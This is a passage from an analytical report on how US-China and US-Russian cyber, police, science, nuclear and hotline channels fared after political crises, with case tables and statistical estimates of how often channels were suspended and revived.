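Only part of the improvement lasted. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he thought there were still far fewer attacks than before 2015. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. It alleged that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, which had taken part in the dialogue to help enforce the promise.

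The agreement probably helped keep commercial hacking down for two or three years, but the meetings contributed little to the decline. Decisions by China's leaders seem to have driven changes in both the hacking and the talks, as with the interceptions of American aircraft.

### One round in 2017

Donald Trump and Xi merged the ministerial dialogue into a new Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, one of four dialogues they created in April 2017. It met on 4 October 2017, ten months after the last ministerial round, so the change of president did not interrupt the talks. The two sides said that everything agreed since 2015 remained valid and promised to maintain the hotline, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). Cybercrime was now one of four topics, alongside drugs, fugitives and the return of migrants. The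 ministers wanted enough progress "to make possible another Dialogue in 2018".

The second round never took place. Neither government is known to have announced an end to the dialogue, and no single crisis stopped it. The hacking complaint, which police ministers had met to discuss, became part of a trade war. In March 2018 the US trade representative accused China of continuing to steal from American companies through computer intrusions, and used the finding to justify tariffs.

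### Cyber contact since then

The dialogue passed the five-year limit in October 2022 and counts as lapsed. The FBI runs four joint groups with the Chinese police, including one on online fraud, but none is assigned to discuss what the two states do to each other's networks.

That subject has come up at other meetings instead. In April 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, joined Antony Blinken in China for a long meeting with the foreign minister, Wang Yi. Fick said they had discussed Volt Typhoon "directly", according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*. Volt Typhoon is the American name for break-ins at power, water, transport and communications companies, which Washington attributes to China.

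Officials met again in Geneva that December. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the Chinese side made remarks the Americans took as an admission that China was behind Volt Typhoon, and as a warning over Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. The meeting was secret, and the account comes from the American side.

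A month later Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, gave a very different public account. He said that China had rejected accusations made without evidence and had complained of American attacks on Chinese infrastructure. He added that China was willing to hold a dialogue whichever party governed in Washington (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei Takes an Interview* (2025)).

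The pattern repeated in October 2026, when American officials announced that they had seized seven internet domains that helped Chinese hackers probe critical infrastructure. Zhang (2026) reported in *China urges US to build stable cyberspace relations* that Beijing objected to "double standards" and called for "equal dialogue and negotiation". No standing body existed for such a dialogue. Some cyber issues may move to the AI talks, since curbing AI-directed cyberattacks was at the top of Washington's list for the September summit, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*.

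### The US-Russian measures of 2013

In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on confidence measures to reduce the risk of one side misreading the other. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malware. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry messages about serious cyber incidents, and a secure phone line would connect the White House cyber coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

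The presidents also created a working group on the wider problem. According to the White House, it first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013. The group was part of the US-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission, which Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev had founded in 2009. The commission's 21 working groups covered subjects from counterterrorism to energy and had held hundreds of meetings.

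### The commission's suspension in 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States told Moscow that it would skip the next two working group meetings, one on innovation in Minneapolis and one on drugs in Moscow. A senior American official told RFE/RL that smaller meetings on the media and energy security were also off and that nothing else was scheduled. The last meeting had been on 26 February.

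The State Department's website described this more mildly, as a temporary suspension of "several projects" whose money would go to Ukraine, according to Interfax's *U.S. suspends several cooperation projects with Russia, diverts funding to Ukraine*. The Russian news agency TASS counted around 20 frozen working groups. The higher count fits the meeting record better. Even with 200 meetings in less than five years, the 21 groups would each have averaged about two a year, so nearly all of them would have had one due in the following twelve months. The United States had already left the civil society group in January 2013, in protest at Russian restrictions on private organisations.

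Everyday contact on counterterrorism continued for a time, much as scientists had kept visiting each other after 1980, but the commission did not return. In August 2015 Sergey Lavrov said he was hearing signals that Washington would like to restart it. Victoria Nuland, an assistant secretary of state, replied that there would be "no change in posture", according to The Moscow Times' *A Desperate Kremlin Misreads Washington* (2015). James Collins, a former US ambassador to Moscow, supported a response to the annexation but feared that the Americans were cutting off contacts they needed.

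American and Russian cyber officials reportedly met in Geneva in April 2016 to review the 2013 measures, though not as a meeting of the old working group. By the end of that year the US government was accusing Russia of hacking the Democratic Party to influence the presidential election. In July 2017 Trump announced that he and Putin had discussed a joint cyber security unit. He abandoned the idea within a day, after fellow Republicans ridiculed it.

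### The ransomware talks of 2021

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 a gang that American investigators believed was in Russia used it against the company running the largest fuel pipeline on the US east coast, and drivers queued for petrol. The following month in Geneva, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed that experts from the White House and the Kremlin would discuss such cases. The Americans passed on information about suspects and asked the Russians to act on it.

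The talks produced one visible result. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service announced raids on 14 alleged members of REvil, one of the most damaging gangs. An American official said one of the men arrested was responsible for the pipeline attack. By then Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border, and Moscow may have hoped the arrests would win goodwill.

The contacts between US and Russian ransomware experts stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In April a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council said that the United States had withdrawn and closed the channel. Washington broke off the strategic stability dialogue at the same time, so its decision to leave the ransomware talks had little to do with what the experts had achieved.

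### Quarrels about a channel's own subject

The usual explanation for this record is that the officials meet to discuss hacking, which is also what their governments quarrel about. A climate group can meet during a naval dispute without having to discuss it, whereas a cyber group has to face the hacking dispute at every session. This explanation fits China's reaction in 2014, when the Justice Department brought charges over the thefts that the working group was supposed to discuss. To Beijing, the charges made the group look like a sham.

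Hacking does not explain well why the Russian talks stopped. Crimea and the war in Ukraine were not disputes over hacking, and the US-Russian presidential commission's groups on innovation and energy stopped along with its cyber group. Hacking has also started talks. US pressure over stolen trade secrets led to the 2015 agreement with China, and the Colonial Pipeline attack led to the US-Russian expert meetings of 2021.

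Other fields give a mixed result too. Four channels kept going through a dispute about their own subject:

- the Incidents at Sea review, after the *Harlan County* encounters in 1980
- the US-China maritime talks, after the EP-3 collision
- the Standing Consultative Commission, during the argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar
- the US-China drug talks, during the fentanyl tariffs of 2025

Three dialogues did not survive. The shootdown of the Korean airliner ended the transportation agreement, the Cox Report ended the laboratory exchanges, and the deployment of American missiles halted the Geneva negotiations for more than a year. These cases are too few and too different to give a survival rate. But the first three survivors, unlike the three that broke down, existed to hear complaints, so a new complaint gave them more work.

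The cyber working group was also meant to hear complaints, but unlike the naval and nuclear bodies, it lacked an agreed rule that officials could cite and evidence that both sides could see. In 2014 the governments had no agreed rule against commercial hacking. They adopted one in 2015, and the ministers then met four times in two years, counting the 2017 round. Both crews see a near collision at sea, but an intrusion may be visible only to the victim's investigators or to spies. A government may reveal how it detected the intrusion if it proves its accusation, but withholding the proof invites the answer that Wang Lei gave.

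Cyber talks also rested on presidential statements rather than a treaty, which alone would make them easy to drop. But the climate envoys' talks were just as informal and resumed within three months of the Pelosi visit, so informality cannot be the whole explanation. There are too few cases to measure the effects of the subject and the missing treaty separately.

### The coded cases

The main rate excludes the cyber working group's row for the 2014 hacking charges, one of the fifteen shocks, because the charges concerned the group's own subject. The 21 commission groups share a row because one decision stopped them all. The US-Russian cyber group was part of the commission and appears separately only to show its history, so a forecaster should not count it twice. Pelosi's visit has no row because no cyber meeting was due in 2022 or 2023. The table also omits the 2013 emergency links because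 their use is too poorly documented to code.

| Channel | Shock | Next due meeting | Who acted | Outcome within 12 months | Months to next meeting | State after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China cyber working group | Hacking charges, May 2014 (own subject) | About mid-2014 | China, 19 May 2014 | Suspended | 18 (ministerial dialogue) | Successor idle since Oct 2017 |
| Ministerial cybercrime dialogue | Trump succeeds Obama, Jan 2017 (change of government) | 2017 (yearly) | Nobody | Continued under a new name | 8 | Hollowed out; lapsed Oct 2022 |
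| Senior Experts Group | Trump succeeds Obama, Jan 2017 (change of government) | Nov 2016 (overdue) | Not known | Missed | None known | Inactive |
| Presidential Commission, 21 working groups | Crimea, Mar 2014 | Apr 2014 (innovation); June 2014 (drugs) | US, Mar 2014 | Suspended | None known | Lapsed |
| US-Russian cyber working group (part of the commission) | Crimea, Mar 2014 | 2014; no date known | US, Mar 2014 | Suspended | None known as a group; other cyber talks after about 25 | Lapsed |
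| US-Russian ransomware experts | Ukraine, Feb 2022 | No fixed date | US, by Russia's account | Suspended | None known in 57 | Due Feb 2027; inactive in 2026 |

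## Hotlines: whether a surviving channel is answered in a crisis

Hotlines have no scheduled meetings, so their survival can't be judged by missed meetings, as a working group's can. The leaders' line between Washington and Moscow has worked since August 1963, through all five US-Russian shocks, and the defence line between Washington and Beijing has existed since 2008, so both count as survivors. But on 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused.

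Hotlines need two entries, one for survival and one for use. The survival entry shows whether the line is still connected. The use entry shows whether a government tried to make contact in a particular crisis and whether the other side answered. An answer means that someone with authority to speak replied by the same route within two days. If nobody tried the line, that is not evidence of success or failure.

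### The Washington-Moscow link

The 1963 link was a teletype, not the red telephone of films. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a specialist history, the designers preferred writing because a telephone call demands an immediate response, which may be misguided or misunderstood. Fax machines replaced the teletype in the 1980s, and email replaced the fax machines in 2008.

The Washington-Moscow link is reserved for heads of government. At the Pentagon, six two-person teams work eight-hour shifts under an officer who serves as the president's translator. When a real message arrives from Moscow, they lock the doors and come under the president's direct command.

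Washington and Moscow test their hotline every hour, according to Maranzani. During the Cold War, the Pentagon's test messages included the rules of golf, a good test of Soviet translators because the Soviets did not play it, and Moscow sent an account of 17th-century Russian hairstyles (Los Angeles Times (1985)). Frequent tests quickly reveal a broken line or a refusal to respond. North and South Korea use their lines daily, so the South knew at once when the North stopped answering in February 2016, and it knew that contact was back when the North picked up on 3 January 2018 (Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*).

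The 1963 memorandum commits each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require the leader to reply. Miller (2020) explains in *Nuclear Hotlines* that a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents named some occasions for using the hotline, such as a missile launch that the other side might misread.

The best-documented use of the link came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Neither side used it for more than three weeks beforehand, as the crisis grew. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message on the first day of fighting, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American ship, Johnson told Kosygin about the attack over the link, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin threatened action, "including military", unless Israel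 stopped fighting. Johnson sent a calm reply and moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, found that government procedures sometimes delayed messages more than the hotline itself did. The Soviet leadership seems to have agreed on the text of one message during the night of 5 June but sent it about ten hours later.

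Simon and Simon, in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, traced how Leonid Brezhnev responded to President Jimmy Carter's hotline messages on six subjects between 1977 and 1980. Brezhnev replied over the hotline within two days about Lebanon, China's attack on Vietnam, a Soviet brigade in Cuba and the invasion of Afghanistan. He answered a message about arms negotiations through ordinary diplomatic channels, and Soviet officials privately asked the Americans to keep the hotline for emergencies. He ignored Carter's December 1980 warning about Poland.

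Simon and Simon argue that Brezhnev kept replying, in increasingly hostile terms, because he wanted to preserve the link. Once Carter had lost the election, ignoring him no longer put the link at risk. The Polish message may also have been easy to ignore because it only gave notice of a public statement.

Simon and Simon count eleven Cold War episodes in which either side used the link. Neither government has published a list, and accounts of later uses conflict. In 2016, President Barack Obama protested to Moscow over Russian interference in the American election. According to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, the message went over the leaders' link, but Walker and Facini (2022) write in *Atlas of Crisis Communications* that it went over a separate cyber line.

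### Unanswered calls to Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have had a hotline since 1998. Walker and Facini found that the leaders had apparently never used it, even after the Belgrade embassy bombing of May 1999. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May, a week after the bombing. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) argues that governments have come to value such lines more for prestige than for their use in crises, which fits the US-China line.

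After the EP-3 collision in April 2001, the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach Chinese officials by ordinary telephone, but nobody took his calls. About twelve hours passed before an assistant foreign minister met him, and by then the American crew was in Chinese custody. Prueher was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but neither government had named anyone to answer such a call, tested the arrangement or agreed on what a caller could expect.

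The Pentagon proposed a defence telephone link in February 2004. The Chinese military agreed in principle in November 2007, and the two sides signed an agreement in February 2008. That May, Admiral Timothy Keating, the American commander in the Pacific, used it to tell a Chinese deputy chief of staff, Ma Xiaotian, about two transport planes bringing relief supplies after the Sichuan earthquake. The call showed that the equipment worked, but both sides wanted the aid to arrive, so it did not test whether China would answer in a dispute.

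The first opportunity to see whether China would answer came in March 2009, with the harassment of the Impeccable. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told reporters that he had not used the link, so the episode is not evidence that China would have ignored a call. Kan reports that China's chief of general staff did not promise until May 2011 that his side would actually use the link.

Commanders, chiefs of staff and ministers may all speak over the link, but the side receiving a request decides whether to accept it. Taking a call commits neither side to anything beyond the conversation. Kan mentions no regular tests in her history, and notes that officials were still considering whether to use the link for routine business such as arranging visits. Kurt Campbell of the White House said in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried a hotline to China, it had "just rung in an empty room".

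But China has sometimes answered, including in one case when it was the side that needed reassurance. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. They spoke again in January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Milley later told the Senate that the Chinese side had requested the second call.

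Contact was much harder after Pelosi's visit in August 2022. Senior Chinese officers did not return the Pentagon's calls, and a source told Glaser that Chinese officials refused to speak to their American counterparts for almost two weeks. Six months later, China's defence ministry refused Austin's call about the balloon and then said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Austin did not have a substantive talk with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024.

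### What each side expects of an open line

When China refused to talk after the balloon shootdown, the Pentagon responded that lines between the two militaries were especially important at such moments. American officials think that during a crisis a misread manoeuvre could start a fight, so in their view the refusal defeated the purpose of the link.

Chinese officials see the danger as starting earlier, when American ships and aircraft approach China's coast. In this view, if a telephone call can limit the consequences of a close encounter, Washington has less reason to avoid such encounters, much as a driver wearing a seat belt may feel safer speeding. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued in Singapore in June 2023 that foreign ships and aircraft could prevent incidents by staying away. But Beijing's position has not been uniform. In late 2010 an earlier defence minister, Liang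 Guanglie, acknowledged that an accident could raise tension and compared such an accident to a gun going off during cleaning.

The Chinese argument has some logic. In 1967 Johnson used the hotline to explain himself to Kosygin while moving his fleet towards Syria, and this may have made the move less risky. But refusing calls has not ended the American reconnaissance flights that Beijing opposes. They continued after China left calls unanswered in 2001 and during the freeze that followed Pelosi's visit.

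Calls may also go unanswered because a Chinese officer cannot speak until the Communist Party's leaders have decided what to say. After China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test in January 2007, its foreign ministry said nothing publicly for twelve days, and Kan describes doubts about how well the military and civilian officials coordinated. Slow decision-making would explain the delay in 2001 better than the refusal in 2023, for which China gave a political reason.

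### The lines over Syria and Ukraine

Deconfliction lines help two militaries operating in the same area avoid each other. The United States and Russia set one up for Syria in October 2015. Duty officers at the two air operations centres could answer without waiting for ministers. On calls, officers shared information about flights, which did not commit either side to approving the other's operations.

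Russia announced it was suspending its deconfliction arrangement with the United States in Syria after American missiles struck a Syrian air base in April 2017. Yet by that August, Miller notes, the two sides were reportedly using the deconfliction line up to ten or twelve times a day. With so many calls, separate tests were hardly necessary. Walker and Facini listed the line as discontinued in July 2022, though American officers were still describing calls on it in 2023.

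An answer could also be wrong. In February 2018 a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked an American outpost in eastern Syria. Russian officers told the Americans over the line that the force was not theirs, and American aircraft then killed many of the attackers.

In March 2022 the Pentagon and Russia's defence ministry opened a similar line for the war in Ukraine, connecting the US European Command in Germany with the ministry in Moscow. American officials said they tested it daily and the Russians picked up. By the end of November the Americans had used it only once for a real message, about Russian operations near important Ukrainian infrastructure. As with the Syria line, calls conveyed concerns or warnings without binding either side.

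Senior officers were harder to reach. A dedicated telephone had linked the two countries' defence chiefs since 1994, according to Pulse's *The hotlines between governments in times of crisis*. But the Russian defence minister and chief of staff declined calls from Austin and Milley for almost three months after the invasion, while Russian duty officers answered the new line every day. The duty officers' low rank probably helped, because they could confirm a message without appearing to make a political concession. The ministers were talking again by March 2023, when they spoke the day after a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea.

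### The use rate

The table lists the crises in which one side is known to have tried to make contact and the result is clear. It omits Carter's arms control message, which was not about a crisis, and the routine traffic over Syria. It also omits the leaders' exchanges of 1971, 1973 and 1974, because the record of replies is less complete.

| Crisis | Contact tried | Answered within two days |
|---|---|---|
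| Arab-Israeli war, 1967 | Moscow link | Yes |
| Lebanon, 1978 | Moscow link | Yes |
| China's attack on Vietnam, 1979 | Moscow link | Yes |
| Soviet brigade in Cuba, 1979 | Moscow link | Yes |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | Moscow link | Yes |
| Poland, 1980 | Moscow link | No |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Defence chiefs' calls to Moscow | No |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Deconfliction line | Yes |
| Black Sea drone, 2023 | Defence ministers' call | Yes |
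| Belgrade bombing, 1999 | President's call to Beijing | No; a week later |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | Ambassador's calls | No; meeting after 12 hours |
| Fear of a US attack, 2020–21 | Military chiefs' calls | Yes |
| Pelosi visit, 2022 | Pentagon calls to Beijing | No |
| Balloon, 2023 | Defence minister's call | No |

Moscow and Washington answered each other in seven of nine attempts. Beijing answered one of five. Two of those five went by ordinary telephone before the defence link existed, and leaving them out raises Beijing's rate to one in three.

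These cases are few, and they are not independent. Five of the nine attempts between Washington and Moscow involved Carter and Brezhnev, and the other four come from two wars. If China had accepted one of the four calls it left unanswered, its answer rate would have doubled to 40 percent.

Publicity probably lowers China's recorded answer rate too. The Pentagon has reason to announce a refused call because it makes Beijing look at fault, whereas an answered call may stay secret. Milley's calls became widely known only through a book published in 2021. For the AI incident channel, a forecaster could reasonably start with a chance of about one in three that China would answer an American call during a political crisis, though the record is consistent with anything from one in ten to six in ten.

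## Turning the case histories into rates

The case histories give 54 channel-shock pairs with a known outcome, across thirteen political crises. In 30 of them (56 percent), the crisis led to a suspension. About half of the suspended channels met again within five years. Both figures are less certain than figures based on 54 cases would normally be, because they depend heavily on two decisions, Washington's in January 1980 and Beijing's in August 2022. If each crisis counts once, the suspension rate is 49 percent, with a plausible range of 24 to 74 percent.

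### Combining the tables

The case histories did not all measure channels in the same way. For the US-Soviet science agreements, some entries gave the next committee meeting and others the next meeting of experts. The combined count uses the level at which Washington had stopped the meetings, which was usually the joint committee and, for space, the planetary working group. On this measure, the agriculture agreement took 65 months to revive, not 30, and the transportation and energy agreements never revived.

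The rates count only channels that were active when a crisis began, because a suspended channel cannot be suspended again. Most of the science committees were still idle during the crises over Poland and the Korean airliner, so only three of the nineteen pairs of channel and crisis count. Those are atomic energy in both crises and space in the Polish crisis, since its planetary group had resumed before martial law.

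The count here includes two channels missing from the tables. The US-China mapping group kept working through the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996, and the 2014 notification memorandum kept working after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The count leaves out hotlines, changes of government, the rows marked "extra", pairs with an unknown outcome and three pairs where the crisis was about the channel's own subject. It treats the Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) reviews missed after the annexation of Crimea and after the invasion of Ukraine as suspensions, although neither navy is known to have given a reason. Numbers in brackets are months from the shock to the next meeting.

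| Shock | Continued | Suspended | Suspended, of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1979 | INCSEA; Standing Consultative Commission (SCC); atomic energy | Space (21); agriculture (65); environment, health, housing (none by 54); science and technology, energy, transportation (expired); ocean, artificial heart (not known) | 10 of 13 |
| Poland, 1981 | INCSEA; SCC; INF talks; atomic energy | Space (64) | 1 of 5 |
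| Korean airliner, 1983 | INCSEA; SCC; INF talks; START talks; atomic energy | None | 0 of 5 |
| Crimea, 2014 | New START commission; launch notices | INCSEA (14); Presidential Commission (lapsed) | 2 of 4 |
| Ukraine, 2022 | New START notifications; launch notices | INCSEA, New START commission, strategic stability dialogue, ransomware experts (none in 57) | 4 of 6 |
| Tiananmen, 1989 | None | Military contacts (about 52) | 1 of 1 |
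| Taiwan crisis, 1995–96 | Mapping group | None | 0 of 1 |
| Belgrade, 1999 | None | Consultative Talks (8); MMCA (10) | 2 of 2 |
| EP-3, 2001 | None | Consultative Talks (20) | 1 of 1 |
| Arms sales, 2008 | MMCA; DPCT | Consultative Talks (8) | 1 of 3 |
| Arms sales, 2010 | MMCA; DPCT; Consultative Talks | None | 0 of 3 |
| Hacking charges, 2014 | Climate Change Working Group | None | 0 of 1 |
| Pelosi visit, 2022 | Notification memorandum | Climate (3); DPCT, counternarcotics (17); transnational crime (18); migrant returns (19 at most); MMCA (20); theatre commanders (over 15); legal assistance (not known) | 8 of 9 |
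| All | | | 30 of 54 |

### The uncertainty range

The rate in these cases is 30 out of 54. The rate for future cases could be higher or lower, and an interval shows by how much. Most textbooks build one by adding and subtracting a margin based on the bell curve, which works badly for small samples. All six of the police and cyber pairs in the table ended in suspension, and for six out of six the textbook formula gives 100 percent with a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that a seventh case could not end differently. Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that the textbook interval also misses the true rate more often than it should. When the true rate is 50 percent, a nominal 95 percent interval contains it 95.1 percent of the time with 17 cases but only 91.9 percent of the time with 40.

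The Jeffreys interval is one of two methods that Brown and colleagues recommend for samples of 40 or fewer. It starts with a distribution of possible rates, Beta(0.5, 0.5), that does not strongly favour any value. After *s* suspensions in *n* pairs, the distribution becomes Beta(*s* + 0.5, *n* − *s* + 0.5), and the interval is the middle 95 percent of it. For 30 suspensions in 54 pairs, the distribution is Beta(30.5, 24.5) and the interval is 42 to 68 percent. If the pairs were independent, a forecaster who began with no firm opinion could be 95 percent confident that the underlying rate lay in that range. For six out of six, the interval is 67 to 100 percent, which is more sensible than treating the rate as certain to be 100 percent.

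### Counting each crisis once

The Jeffreys ranges do not account for clustering, a problem that survey researchers also face when they interview whole households. Junker (2010) gives the example in *Clustered Sampling Examples* of a survey that asks married couples whether they are over 65. If husband and wife are always the same age, interviewing 200 people in couples provides only as much information as interviewing 100 of them, one from each couple. When the members of a cluster are merely similar, less information is lost. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, is about 1 + (*M* − 1)ρ, where *M* is the cluster's size and ρ measures how alike its members are, from about 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). In another of his examples, testing 500 pupils at five schools gives about the same precision as testing 100 pupils drawn from the whole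 district.

The crises differ in size, so *M* has to be an average that weights each crisis by its number of pairs, which gives 7. Comparing the variation between crises with the variation within them gives a ρ of about 0.35. The design effect is then 1 + 6 × 0.35, or 3.1, so the 54 pairs carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The estimate stays at 56 percent, but the range widens to between 33 and 77 percent.

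A simpler correction is to average the share suspended in each of the thirteen crises. The result is 49 percent, with a range of 24 to 74 percent if the crises are treated as thirteen cases. This method is also flawed, because it gives Tiananmen, with one recorded entry, as much weight as Pelosi's visit, with nine. Under both corrections, the suspension rate is probably between a quarter and three quarters.

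### Channels that are still suspended

Measuring how long suspensions last is harder, because some have not ended. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that its value is only partly known. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, describe three kinds, and the table contains all of them:

- Right censoring: the event had not happened when observation ended. The four channels suspended over Ukraine had gone 57 months without meeting by December 2026.
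- Left censoring: the event happened before a known date, but nobody knows how long before. American and Chinese officials had resumed work on returning migrants by March 2024.
- Interval censoring: the event happened between two dates. US-China military contacts resumed at some point in the autumn of 1993.

Of the 19 channels whose fate after five years is known, 13 had revived, or 68 percent. Leaving out the eight unfinished cases biases this rate upward, since seven of them had already been suspended for at least 54 months. Counting all eight as failures could make the rate too low, because some may still revive.

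The Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, estimates the share of channels still suspended at any given month. For each month in which a channel revived, the forecaster divides the number still suspended afterwards by the number suspended just before, then multiplies together all the fractions up to the given month. A censored case, whose status is unknown after a certain month, counts until that month and then drops out of the calculation.

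Three of the 30 suspensions have no usable duration, which leaves 27. Four of these, the three expired science agreements and the Presidential Commission, are counted as never revived, because censoring them at expiry would assume that they had the same chance of revival as agreements still in force. The suspension of migrant returns is counted as lasting 19 months, and the 1989 suspension of military contacts as lasting 52.

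| Month | Suspended just before | Revived | Fraction still suspended | Share still suspended since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 1 | 26/27 | 96% |
| 8 | 26 | 2 | 24/26 | 89% |
| 10 | 24 | 1 | 23/24 | 85% |
| 14 | 23 | 1 | 22/23 | 81% |
| 17 | 21 | 2 | 19/21 | 74% |
| 18 | 19 | 1 | 18/19 | 70% |
| 19 | 18 | 1 | 17/18 | 66% |
| 20 | 17 | 2 | 15/17 | 58% |
| 21 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 54% |
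| 52 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 50% |

Without censoring, the method reduces to an ordinary fraction, as *Survival Analysis Part I* points out. In the first four rows, for example, 22 of 27 is 81 percent. The theatre commanders' talks drop out of the count after month 14 because they were still suspended at 15 months and the date they resumed is not known. The number counted as suspended therefore falls from 22 to 21 without a revival.

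By month 60, an estimated 50 percent of suspended channels had revived, with a range of 30 to 69 percent (Kaplan-Meier estimate, with the range from Greenwood's formula). Nearly all the revivals came between months 3 and 21. For more than two years after that, almost no channels revived.

Among the 15 channels that eventually revived, the median suspension lasted 18 months. Among all suspended channels, slightly more than half were still suspended after 60 months, so the overall median is longer than that. The next revivals came in months 64 and 65, but by then only six cases remained under observation, too few to determine the median. The 18-month figure is therefore a fair guide to how long a break will last if it ends, but it doesn't indicate how likely a break is to end.

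The method also assumes that censored cases had the same prospects as the others, which is doubtful here. The environment, health and housing committees are censored at month 54, just when Reagan had announced steps to revive them, so their prospects were probably better than average. The New START commission's prospects were probably worse, because its treaty expired in February 2026.

### Hollowed-out channels

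Five years after the shock, 23 of the 36 pairs whose condition is known were active, seven had ended and six were hollowed out. Those six are 17 percent of the total, with a range of 7 to 31 percent, and all of them involve the American decision of January 1980. INCSEA will probably also count as hollowed out in February 2027, five years after the invasion of Ukraine, unless the two navies meet before then.

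Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, found more hollowing out among international economic organisations such as regional trade blocs. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. About 52 percent were alive, 10 percent were dead and 38 percent were "zombies", which kept operating without much progress. These organisations have offices, budgets and permanent staff, which can keep them running after they stop being useful. Most technical channels have none of these, so they are probably more likely to disappear when governments lose interest.

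The next table gives the main rates, first counting each pair once, then counting each crisis once. Too many cases are unresolved to give the five-year revival rate by crisis.

| Outcome | By pair | Range | By crisis | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended within 12 months | 56% (30 of 54) | 42–68% | 49% | 24–74% |
| Revived within 12 months of the shock | 15% (4 of 27) | 5–32% | 24% | 6–56% |
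| Revived within 24 months | 46% (12 of 26) | 28–65% | 51% | 22–80% |
| Revived within 60 months | 50% (Kaplan-Meier) | 30–69% | Not estimated | |
| Hollowed out after five years | 17% (6 of 36) | 7–31% | 5% | 0–30% |

### Rates by field and by pair of countries

Dividing the cases into groups leaves few in each. The ranges below treat pairs as independent, so they are all too narrow. The revival column excludes channels whose status at 24 months is unknown.

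| Group | Suspended within 12 months | Range | Revived within 24 months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval and military | 10 of 20 (50%) | 29–71% | 7 of 9 (78%) | 46–95% |
| Science and climate | 12 of 16 (75%) | 51–91% | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4–50% |
| Nuclear | 2 of 12 (17%) | 4–44% | 0 of 2 | 0–67% |
| Police, cyber and mixed | 6 of 6 (100%) | 67–100% | 3 of 5 (60%) | 20–90% |
| US-Russia | 17 of 33 (52%) | 35–68% | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3–36% |
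| US-China | 13 of 21 (62%) | 41–80% | 10 of 11 (91%) | 65–99% |

The ranges for how often crises suspend US-China and US-Russian channels overlap almost completely, so there is no clear evidence that US-China channels are suspended more often. Revival rates differ much more, with ten of eleven suspended US-China channels meeting again within two years, compared with two of fifteen US-Russian ones. Grouping the channels by crisis weakens this result but does not remove it. In four of the five US-China crises that led to suspensions, every channel with a known result revived within two years, while an average of 16 percent did across four US-Russian crises. With so few crises, the ranges for revival also overlap, so the difference is probable but not established.

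Nuclear channels were suspended least often, and the gap between them and the science channels remains after allowing for the usual uncertainty ranges. But ten of the twelve science and climate suspensions came from a single decision in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Standing Consultative Commission, a nuclear channel, met as usual after the invasion, so the difference also holds within that crisis. The police, cyber and mixed group is the least informative because four of its six suspensions came from China's announcement of August 2022 and only one row, the ransomware talks, is purely about cyber security.

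There are even fewer cases for changes of government, with known outcomes for only six channels in January 2017 or January 2025. Two climate groups and the cyber experts' group stopped meeting, while the naval talks, the ministerial cyber dialogue and the drug intelligence group continued. The survival rate is 50 percent, with a range of 17 to 83 percent. The Geneva AI talks of 2024 do not count because no second round was due.

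### From crises to a yearly risk

A forecaster usually wants the chance of suspension in a given year, which also depends on how often crises occur. US-China relations have had seven crises in the 37 and a half years since Tiananmen, or about 0.19 a year, roughly one every five years. The count excludes Tiananmen because the period starts with it, so including it would inflate the rate. The Jeffreys method gives a range of 0.08 to 0.37 a year.

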